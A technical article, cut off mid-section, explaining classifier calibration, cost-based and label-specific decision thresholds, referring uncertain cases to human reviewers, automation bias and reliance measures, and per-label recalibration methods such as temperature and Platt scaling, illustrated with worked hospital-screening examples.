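# Label-specific confidence in AI classifiers and flagging uncertain outputs to human users

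## Confidence scores, calibration and automation bias

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. The input might be a scan of a tumour, with the labels "benign" and "malignant", or an email, with the labels "spam" and "not spam". Most classifiers also give each label a confidence, a number that expresses how probable the label is. Designers can use these numbers to make a system more cautious about some labels than about others. They can also have the system flag uncertain outputs to the user, or refer those cases to a person to decide. Designers hope that people will then check the doubtful cases instead of accepting every output.

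### From scores to decisions

A neural network, the kind of classifier behind most image and text systems, computes one raw score per label. The scores can be any size, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As Pavlovic (2025) explains in *Understanding Model Calibration*, the output is one number between 0 and 1 for each label, and the numbers add up to 1.

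By default, a classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. A threshold changes this by setting the confidence a label must reach before the system acts on it or displays it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%. Patients at or above it are candidates for advanced surgery, and those below it are candidates for a conservative operation. A tumour with a 15% probability of malignancy therefore counts as high-risk, although "benign" is by far the likelier label. The threshold is low because missing a cancer does more harm than operating too extensively. Setting it requires a judgement about consequences that the classifier does not provide, and clinicians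 from different countries put the acceptable range anywhere between 5% and 40%.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A benign tumour scored above it is a false positive, and a malignant tumour scored below it is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Someone looking at a single output usually wants to know its predictive value: of all the cases that get this label, what share truly belong to it? The answer depends on how common the label is, as a formula in Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues' *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) makes plain:

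predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malignant tumours and mislabels 10% of benign ones. Its "malignant" outputs are right 90% of the time if half the tumours are malignant, which is roughly the proportion in the ADNEX validation data. The same classifier's "malignant" outputs are right only about 8% of the time if one tumour in a hundred is malignant.

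### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Of 100 outputs at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. To check this, researchers sort outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct outputs.

Softmax makes a classifier's scores add up to 1, but it doesn't make them match how often the classifier is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still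 reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so one has to measure calibration for each classifier.

Good overall calibration can also hide poor calibration for a particular label. For example, a classifier might label 50 cases "benign" and 50 "malignant", all with 80% confidence. If 48 of the "benign" labels and 32 of the "malignant" labels are correct, 80 of the 100 are correct and the overall calibration looks perfect. But the confidence should be 96% for "benign" and 64% for "malignant". Tests of classwise calibration look for this fault by checking each label's probability separately.

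Discrimination is a separate quality, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Given a random patient with a malignant tumour and a random patient with a benign one, ADNEX gives the malignant case the higher probability 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change this figure, because the ranking would stay the same. But the probabilities would be useless, since even a patient who almost certainly had cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

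A model can also be well calibrated but unable to tell classes apart. Pavlovic describes ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but it never identifies the dogs or the toad. For flagging, this failure is worse than poor calibration, because when right and wrong answers carry the same confidence, users can't use it to decide which ones to check.

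### Three meanings of "more sure on some labels than others"

If a classifier labels a tumour "benign" with 94% confidence, a designer who wants more caution about that label could mean any of three things.

- Correcting the probability. Past records may show that tumours with this output turned out benign only 85% of the time. The system should then put out 85%, and labels whose probabilities are already accurate need no change.
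- Demanding more certainty before acting. The 94% may be accurate, and the hospital may still want 98% before "benign" stands without a doctor's review, while 10% is enough to act on "malignant". This tumour meets neither requirement. It falls into a review band, the range of confidence in which the system gives no final answer and a person decides.
- Altering the displayed confidence to influence the user. The designer may believe the 94% and show 75% anyway, so that the doctor looks harder.

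People often confuse correcting a classifier's probabilities with requiring more certainty before it assigns a label. Work on rare labels shows the difference most clearly. A classifier that seldom meets a label in training tends to miss it later, and a popular remedy, SMOTE, adds synthetic examples of the rare label to the training data. The classifier then finds more of the rare cases, but its probabilities for that label come out too high because the label is far too common in the altered data. Intharah and colleagues conclude from independent studies that tuning the decision threshold achieves the same shift toward the rare label without changing the probabilities. None of the 71 empirical studies of rebalancing they audited reported a measure of calibration. Their evidence covers only tabular data and one family of techniques, though more than 34,000 works cite the original SMOTE paper.

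The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that if calibration is kept separate from setting the threshold, developers can calibrate a classifier once and then adjust the threshold whenever the consequences of errors or the frequencies of the labels change.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reviews earlier research finding that high AI confidence encourages people to use the system, while low confidence can make them prefer human judgement. So a designer can probably make users somewhat more cautious by lowering the displayed confidence score. But the score would then be deliberately inaccurate, and users who compare it with outcomes for long enough may stop believing it.

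### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias means making errors with a machine that one could have avoided alone. People may act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

The terms "commission error" and "omission error" come from research on pilots. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the recommendation. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. A pilot makes an omission error if the aircraft drifts from its altitude under autopilot, no alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing even though the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski,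 Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses both examples and argues that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, so a pilot who follows a bad instruction with nothing to contradict it has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

Omission is easy to forget when designing flags. If a system marks its doubtful outputs, users may take every unmarked output as safe.

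Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting a correct output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) attribute it to people overestimating their own ability or distrusting machines after seeing them err. Psychologists call the second pattern algorithm aversion, and it can persist even when the algorithm demonstrably outperforms the person. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. A warning that makes users suspicious of every output would reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

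### Why people follow the machine

One explanation for automation bias is that people rely on automated cues to avoid the work of checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias. But saving effort cannot fully explain it. If it did, time pressure should reliably make people rely more on the machine, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reviews experiments that conflict on whether it does.

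Another explanation is that people trust a system too much in a particular case because it has usually been right or has that reputation. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one. Telling participants why the automated aid might err raised their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

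Work by Skitka and colleagues suggests that which explanation applies depends on how easy the relevant information is to find. Belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when all of that information was in plain view. When people had to work to find it, the link was weak, and the researchers thought vigilance and effort mattered more.

People may also follow a machine to share responsibility for a decision. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS predict behaviour well, yet preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. Jovchevski and colleagues classify this as institutional pressure rather than automation bias because these users do not overtrust the tool. Accountability does affect automation bias, however. In Skitka's experiments, people made fewer errors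 of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were accountable only for a side task.

In a 2010 synthesis, Parasuraman and Manzey named the lack of case-by-case confidence feedback as one of the conditions that increase automation bias. This gives some early support for flagging uncertain outputs.

### What exactly is wrong with it?

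Deferring to a more reliable source is often sensible, and philosophers have recently disagreed about when it becomes wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user looks at it and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence, but the strong form troubles them more because the user gives up a judgement that people in high-stakes roles owe to those they affect. In their view, the fact that a system is usually right does not justify a decision about a particular patient.

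Their main example of the strong form comes from Rosbach and colleagues, who had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

Those experts may have deferred for good reason, because they were unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was built on data with few gig workers, but still accepts its score for a gig worker. That example is convincing, but the pathologists are a weaker case, because 38 against 29 is close and the same behaviour would have raised accuracy with a somewhat better AI.

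Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for going further and letting the machine's verdict replace one's own reasons. If a system reliably outperforms its user, the argument runs, then mixing in the user's inferior judgement can only lower accuracy. Lange rejects this conclusion. The system may not have considered everything the user knows, and it lacks the hesitation and self-doubt by which people notice that a human expert is on thin ice. He proposes deferring by default, but not when

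- the case lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself,
- there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or
- the user holds evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The disagreement narrows once a user has a specific reason to doubt a specific output. A trustworthy flag would give the user such a reason, and ignoring it would be a mistake according to both Lange's conditions and the loan officer example.

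### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour. The simplest measures of reliance are the agreement fraction (the share of decisions that match the machine's) and the switch fraction (the share of decisions that people change after seeing its output). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) object that neither measure accounts for whether the machine was right.

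How often users agree with a machine can be a very misleading measure of how well they judge its answers. For example, a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones, ending with 100 correct. Another user also accepts 80 answers, but these are the 20 wrong ones and 60 of the right ones, so this user ends with 60 correct.

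Better measures split the count. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept (zero for the first user, 100% for the second), and under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that they reject (zero and 25%). Even these have a gap. A user who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, and one who accepts a right answer might have known it already. For this reason 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then see the machine's output, then decide again. The informative cases are those in which the person's first decision and the machine's output differ in correctness:

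| First decision | Machine's output | Final decision | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the machine |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Researchers use these rows to compute how often people take good advice they needed, and how often they keep a right answer despite bad advice. Because everyone must work through the case before seeing the output, the design can hardly detect people who would otherwise never look at the evidence. A comparison group that works without the machine, like Mosier's pilots with the traditional checklist, detects that failure better.

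Raees and Papangelis report that showing people the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, but this finding comes from a single experiment, and 20 of their 22 studies tested novices. This evidence is too limited to settle whether people make better decisions when they know which outputs are doubtful.

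## Theory: a different threshold for each label

Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. The 10% threshold for ovarian tumours treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessarily extensive operation, and clinicians accept ratios from 1.5 to 19. Decision theory works in the opposite direction, deriving the threshold from how bad each kind of error is.

### The cost formula

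Suppose a hospital screens patients with a classifier that has two labels, "clear" and "disease". A missed disease has a loss of 100, a false alarm has a loss of 5, and a correct output has a loss of zero. The loss could be measured in money or health, as long as both errors use the same unit.

Let p be the calibrated probability that a patient has the disease. Clearing the patient costs 100 × p on average, because a share p of such patients are ill. Calling "disease" costs 5 × (1 − p) on average. The second cost is the lower one when

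p > cost of false positive / (cost of false positive + cost of false negative) = 5 / (5 + 100) = 4.8%

At a probability of 10%, for instance, clearing costs 10 and calling "disease" costs 4.5, although nine out of ten such patients are healthy.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula for cases where correct outputs also have a cost. The formula subtracts the cost of a correct output for the same patient from the cost of each error. If treating a sick patient costs 20, a missed disease is only 80 worse than a correct output, and the threshold rises to 5.9%.

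Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. For example, a bank that earns 1 on a good loan and loses 5 on a bad one should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds 83%. If it also records the missed profit as a loss when it turns a good customer away, it counts the same money twice, and the threshold falls to 71%.

The right threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves a purchase, it loses the whole amount if the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the purchase is honest. The bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 purchase if it exceeds 3.8%.

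### More than two labels

With more labels, the rule is to work out the expected cost of every possible output and choose the lowest:

expected cost of giving label i = sum, over every label j, of (probability that j is true × cost of giving i when j is true)

Say the hospital starts screening for a milder disease, B, alongside the original one, A. Missing B costs 20, and a false alarm for either disease costs 5. Treating a B patient for A costs 10, and treating an A patient for B costs 60. For a patient who is 90% likely to be healthy, 4% likely to have A and 6% likely to have B, the expected costs are

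- 5.2 for "clear" (4% × 100 + 6% × 20),
- 5.1 for "A" (90% × 5 + 6% × 10), and
- 6.9 for "B" (90% × 5 + 4% × 60).

The output with the lowest expected loss is A, the least likely of the three. For a second patient, who is 96% likely to be healthy and 4% likely to have A, the expected loss is 4 for "clear" and 4.8 for "A", so "clear" is the better output. The probability of A is 4% for both patients, so no single cut-off for A can be right for both. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, therefore divide all possible combinations of probabilities into regions, one for each label. A designer who sets one cut-off per label approximates those regions.

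A carelessly chosen cost table can also remove a label altogether. Elkan points out that if giving label B never costs less than giving label A, whatever the patient has, the classifier can avoid ever giving B without increasing the cost.

### Referral as a third choice

So far the classifier has had to label every case. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a rule for when it should decline. In the simplest version, every error has a penalty of 1 and passing a case to a person has a fixed penalty c. The classifier gives the most probable label if that label's probability exceeds 1 − c, and otherwise passes the case on. With two labels and c = 0.2, it passes on cases where each label's probability is between 20% and 80%.

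Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends the rule to unequal error costs. Suppose a human review at the hospital costs 1 and, for now, that reviewers are always right. Clearing a patient automatically has a lower expected cost than a review when 100 × p is below 1, that is, when p is below 1%. Calling "disease" automatically has a lower expected cost than a review when 5 × (1 − p) is below 1, that is, when p is above 80%. Patients with p between these thresholds go to a reviewer.

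| Probability of disease | Cost of "clear" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Clear |
| 3% | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | Review |
| 30% | 30 | 3.5 | 1 | Review |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Disease |

The system thus needs 99% confidence to output "clear" but only 80% to output "disease". In general, the confidence required for a label is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of giving that label wrongly. Each threshold now depends on only one kind of error, so if a missed disease cost 200 instead of 100, "clear" would require 99.5% and "disease" would still require 80%.

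Review is also worthwhile only if its cost is low enough. Without review, the average cost is highest for patients at 4.8%, where either output costs 4.76 on average. If review costs more than that, it is never worthwhile, and no patients fall in the review band. In general, the limit is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, a result Hu takes from earlier work by Pietraszek.

Hu notes that people can often estimate the costs of errors from the application, but usually don't know the cost of a referral. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes two ways to proceed without it. Designers can set a maximum share of cases to refer and get the best performance within that limit, or set a maximum error rate and refer as few cases as possible. If the hospital's doctors have time to review 10% of patients, it can raise the review cost in the formulas until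 the band contains 10% of patients. Both thresholds then move together and still reflect the difference in error costs.

### When the probabilities are wrong

These formulas work only if the scores are true probabilities. Suppose that patients with a score of 1% actually have the disease 3% of the time. The system calculates that clearing one of them has an expected cost of 1, the same as a review, but the true expected cost is 3. If it clears 1,000 such patients, it misses about 30 cases of disease instead of the 10 the hospital expected. Those misses cost 3,000, while reviewing all 1,000 patients would have cost 1,000.

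An error of the same size does much less harm at the other threshold. If a patient scored at 81% really has a 79% chance of disease, an automatic "disease" label costs 1.05, while a review costs 1. An error of two percentage points therefore loses the hospital 2 per patient at the bottom of the scale and 0.05 near the top. In the middle it loses nothing, because patients at 30% and 32% both go to review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) likewise observes that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of a threshold the probability is on. A calibration measure that averages over all scores can therefore look good while the hospital loses heavily on its automatic clearances.

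Errors in the probabilities are another reason to use label-specific thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports results on satellite and aerial images. If patients with a score of 0.3% have a true risk of 1%, the hospital can lower its "clear" threshold from 1% to 0.3%. It can reach the same decisions by keeping the threshold at 1% and correcting the probabilities with one of the methods that researchers have benchmarked.

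It is still worth recording why a threshold was moved, because a threshold that compensates for a miscalibrated label does harm if someone later recalibrates the classifier and forgets to move it back.

Neither repair helps with inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* distinguishes these novel inputs from ambiguous ones, which resemble examples of more than one label. Most classifiers learn only to tell the labels apart, so a scan from an unfamiliar machine can get a confident score and fall outside the review band. Detecting such a scan requires a separate check for novelty.

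### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

Probabilities that were right on the training data can be wrong in use if the labels' base rates are different there. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a common case, in which a classifier is trained on equal numbers of people with and without a disease. The disease is much rarer in the population, so the classifier's probabilities of disease are too high. The correction multiplies each label's probability by the label's new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

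Suppose the hospital's classifier had such a training set, and only 1% of the hospital's patients have the disease. For an output of 90%,

- "disease" becomes 0.90 × (0.01 / 0.50) = 0.018,
- "clear" becomes 0.10 × (0.99 / 0.50) = 0.198, and
- the corrected probability of disease is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198) = 8.3%.

With the correction, the system sends the patient to review, at a loss of 1, instead of automatically assigning the label "disease", at an expected loss of 4.6. The review band of 1% to 80% on the corrected scale corresponds to 50% to 99.7% on the uncorrected scale.

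A shift in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on a population where 1% of patients had the disease, but a specialist clinic uses it on one where 10% do. Patients who score 0.5% now have a 5.2% risk of disease. The system still clears these patients automatically, and the expected loss from each clearance is 5.2 instead of 0.5.

Often nobody knows the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's own outputs on the new cases, without knowing which patients are ill. Their procedure starts from the old base rate, corrects every output, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, the procedure estimated its base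 rate at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. With the true base rate, accuracy would have been 94.0%. For the hospital, an overestimate of that size would turn a true risk of 1% into 1.5%, making it more cautious than necessary.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of sick and healthy patients change, and that each group looks the same in the new place as in the old one. If the specialist clinic also sees the disease at a later stage or uses a different scanner, the formula will give wrong answers. Designers who are unsure of the base rate can choose a classifier using the score proposed in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which averages cost-weighted performance over a plausible range of base rates.

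Developers sometimes try to build the costs into the training data instead. An algorithm that decides at 50% will behave as if its threshold were 4.8% if it trains on only one in twenty of the healthy cases, according to another of Elkan's formulas. But Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, and Intharah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SMOTE. The case for this is stronger when the hospital uses a review band, because a single altered training set cannot produce the band's two thresholds.

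### When reviewers defer to the machine

Setting the review cost at a fixed 1 means assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. Most research assumes a constant cost, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, although in reality it may vary. Chow's rule can handle a variable cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that depends on the case, so the system compares the expected cost of an error in each case with the cost of reviewing that case. The review cost is hard to determine, particularly if reviewers are prone to automation bias.

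If the hospital's reviewers accept the machine's answer unexamined three times out of four and get the remaining cases right, the review band shrinks from 1%–80% to 4%–20%. The machine's answer is the label with the lower expected cost without a review, which is "clear" below 4.8% and "disease" above it. For a patient at 4%, clearing has an expected cost of 4. A review has the same expected cost: 1 for the reviewer's time plus three quarters of that 4. For a patient at 20%, the "disease" label and a review also have an expected cost of 4 each. Below 4% and above 20%, deciding automatically has a lower expected cost than a review. If reviewers accept the machine's answer unexamined in 79% of cases, the band disappears.

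So when reviewers defer to the machine, the hospital has a reason to let it decide more cases. A patient at 3% used to get a careful review at a cost of 1, and is now cleared automatically at an expected cost of 3. This is the best the hospital can do with its present reviewers, but it would gain far more by making the reviews careful again.

The confidence an AI displays may affect how careful people are. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy they found automates the confident cases and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

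Unequal error costs make such a policy harder to apply. The hospital refers a patient with a 3% chance of disease because missing the disease is much worse than making an unnecessary referral. But the reviewer's screen shows the same case as "clear" with 97% confidence. If the effect in the fact-checking experiment carries over, the reviewer will be less careful with many of the cases that the cost formula marks as doubtful.

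### When calibrated confidence is not enough

The rules above determine when a system acts and when it refers a case to a person. In many workplaces, however, a person makes every decision and the classifier only supplies a score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even with perfectly calibrated scores, the person may be unable to make the best possible decisions.

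In their model, the user first forms a confidence of their own, on a scale with a few levels such as low, medium and high. The user may know things that the classifier does not. The user then sees the classifier's confidence and decides. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call users rational if they respond consistently: a doctor who would treat a patient at some pair of confidence levels would also treat if either level were higher and everything else were the same. The theorem states that there are infinitely many situations in which

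- the classifier is perfectly calibrated,
- the user's own confidence rises with the true risk, and
- every consistent way of combining the two is worse than the best possible way.

The proof constructs an example, and the hospital's costs fit into it. Take six equally large groups of patients, in which the true risk of disease is either 1% or 31%:

| Doctor's suspicion | Classifier's score 11% | Classifier's score 16% | Classifier's score 31% |
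|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 1% | 31% | no patients |
| High | 31% | 1% | 31% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since the risks in each column average to the score above them. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, with average risks of 1%, 16% and 21%. Without further review, the best policy is to call "disease" in the 31% groups and clear the 1% groups. But among patients with a score of 16%, the doctor would then have to call "disease" for those who arouse medium suspicion and clear those who arouse high suspicion, which a consistent doctor will not do. The best consistent policy is to call "disease" for both, which raises the average cost per patient from 2.23 to 2.88.

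Such a tidy arrangement is unlikely in practice, but the proof requires only one pair of groups that are in the wrong order and on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. The problem occurs because the score is right on average over all levels of suspicion but wrong within each level. A classifier can have this problem even if its score is the exact risk given everything in its data, because the doctor's suspicion also reflects information that isn't in the data.

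Calling these users "rational" is debatable, because a doctor who had the table could follow it without being irrational. The theorem is better understood as a result about what people are likely to discover, because users seldom have such a table and few would think of trusting a high score less than a low one.

The remedy is a condition called human alignment. It requires that if the user and the classifier are both at least as confident of disease in one group of patients as in another, disease is at least as common in the first group. When this holds, one of the consistent policies is also the best policy. When disease rates are out of order by at most α, some consistent policy costs at most a fixed multiple of α more than the best policy. With the hospital's costs, that multiple is 107.5, so one percentage point of misalignment could add up to 1.08 per patient, about the cost of a review.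 The guarantee is very loose, though. In the table, the rates are out of order by 30 points, which allows a loss of about 32, but the doctor loses only 0.66.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the classifier separately for each level of the user's confidence, just as classwise calibration checks each label separately. In the example, the doctor would first enter their level of suspicion, and the system would then display either 1% or 31%. This requires enough past cases at every level of confidence, and users who are willing to state their confidence before they see the score.

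Alignment also simplifies what the user has to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy is a threshold on the classifier's confidence that depends on the user's own confidence. A doctor who already suspects the disease should act on a lower score than one who does not. With three levels of suspicion and 100 possible scores, the doctor has to learn three thresholds instead of the right decision for 300 combinations. But the result applies only if the user finds out the truth after every case, and a screening clinic may never learn whether the patients it cleared had the disease.

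Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their assumptions about users on existing data from 471 people, who made 15,063 predictions in four simple tasks. People raised their own confidence more when the classifier's confidence was higher, as the definition of consistency requires. People with the classifier's help outperformed the classifier alone in only one task, recognising US cities from photographs, which was also the task with the best alignment. The tasks differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of alignment. In a later paper, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) deliberately varied alignment in a card-game experiment with 703 people and found better decisions where alignment was closer.

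### What the models assume about people

Elkan's formula does not model the user. Chow's rule includes the reviewer only as a penalty for sending a case to review, and the alignment theorem assumes a consistent user who wants the best average outcome. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who have a specific flaw, correlation neglect, which means they treat the machine's advice as independent of their own information even when both rest on the same evidence.

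This flaw could defeat the purpose of a referral. Suppose a patient comes from a group in which 10% have the disease, and a clean scan cuts the odds tenfold, to a probability of 1.1%, which is just inside the review band. The doctor reads the scan and also arrives at 1.1%, then sees the classifier's 1.1% and treats it as further evidence against disease. The doctor cuts the odds tenfold again, to a probability of 0.1%, and clears the patient without a further look, although the classifier has added no information.

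Agarwal and colleagues found that participants in the fact-checking experiment instead gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. A hospital can use theory to work out the consequences of either mistake, but not to find out which one its doctors make or in what share of cases reviewers accept the machine's answer without examining it. In the hospital example, a rise in that share from 75% to 79% eliminates the review band.

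The formulas also leave out the risk that users take every unmarked output as safe. They treat an automatic "clear" at 0.5% as final, with an expected cost of 0.5. If doctors used to glance at those scans and occasionally caught a missed disease, the calculation omits the loss of those catches.

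## Benchmark tests: recalibrating each label separately

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images A and 100 images B, all at 80% confidence, and 90% of the A labels and 70% of the B labels are correct. As with the "benign" and "malignant" labels earlier, the two errors cancel out in the overall calibration. Raising every confidence score would improve calibration for A but worsen it for B, and lowering every score would do the reverse, so each label needs its own correction.

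Researchers have devised many such corrections and compared them on public datasets. In a typical test, they fit the correction to a trained classifier using a calibration set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. They then score the corrected probabilities on further examples. No users take part, so these tests measure whether the probabilities are right, not whether anyone makes better decisions with them.

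### Measuring calibration label by label

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, distinguish three kinds of calibration.

- Confidence calibration concerns only the top answer. Of the cases whose likeliest label has a probability of 80%, 80% should have that label.
- Classwise calibration concerns every label's probability, whether or not that label is the top answer. Of all the cases with a 20% probability of A, 20% should be A.
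- Full multiclass calibration concerns the whole set of probabilities. Of the cases rated 70% benign, 20% borderline and 10% malignant, the three labels should occur in exactly those proportions.

The classifier in the example has confidence calibration but not classwise calibration. Even with classwise calibration, a 20% probability of "borderline" could be right on average but too high when "benign" is the most likely label and too low when "malignant" is. Full calibration rules this out but is hard to check, because few cases share the same set of probabilities. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *h-calibration* that one way of estimating full calibration needs exponentially more data as the number of labels grows.

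Kull and colleagues therefore propose a classwise version of the usual calibration error. For each label, it sorts all cases into bins by their probability of that label:

classwise calibration error = (1 / number of labels) × sum, over every label and bin, of (share of all cases in the bin × gap between the label's average probability and its actual frequency in the bin)

In the example, the classifier gives half the images an 80% probability of A, and 90% of them are A. It gives the other half a 20% probability of A, and 30% of them are A. Both gaps are 10 percentage points, so the error for A is 10 points. The error for B is also 10 points, and so is the average across the two labels. The ordinary calibration error, which uses only the top answers, is zero.

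The classwise average can make a classifier with many labels look better calibrated than it is. For any one label, most cases have a probability near zero, and those probabilities are nearly always right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images get a rare label at 90% confidence, and only five of them are correct. The other 990 don't have the label, and their probability for it is near zero. The 40-point gap affects only 1% of the images, so the label's average error is 0.4 points. But a user who sees the rare label is relying on a confidence that is 40 points too high.

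Top-label calibration comes closer to what this user needs to know. It takes only the cases with a given predicted label and confidence, and compares that confidence with how often the label is right (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022, *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*). None of the benchmark results below use this measure.

### How the corrections work

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced, divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 2, they give 51%, 31% and 19%. The fitting procedure chooses the temperature with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the true label), so it penalises confident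 mistakes heavily. In the example, the best temperature is 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

One-versus-rest correction turns each label into a yes-or-no question ("A or not A?") and fits a separate correction to each. There are three common ways to do this.

- Platt scaling converts the probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by a slope, adds a shift, and converts the result back.
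- Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the share of its cases that have the label.
- Isotonic regression also uses observed shares, but it finds the groups itself. It merges neighbouring groups until the share never falls as the original probability rises.

Platt scaling fully corrects the probabilities in the example. With a slope of 1.10 and a shift of 0.67 for A, 80% becomes 90% and 20% becomes 30%. It also changes some labels. An image with a 40% probability of A switches from B to A because the correction raises that probability to 56%. With three or more labels, the separately corrected probabilities no longer add up to 1. The system has to rescale them, and Kull and colleagues point out that the rescaled probabilities may not be calibrated.

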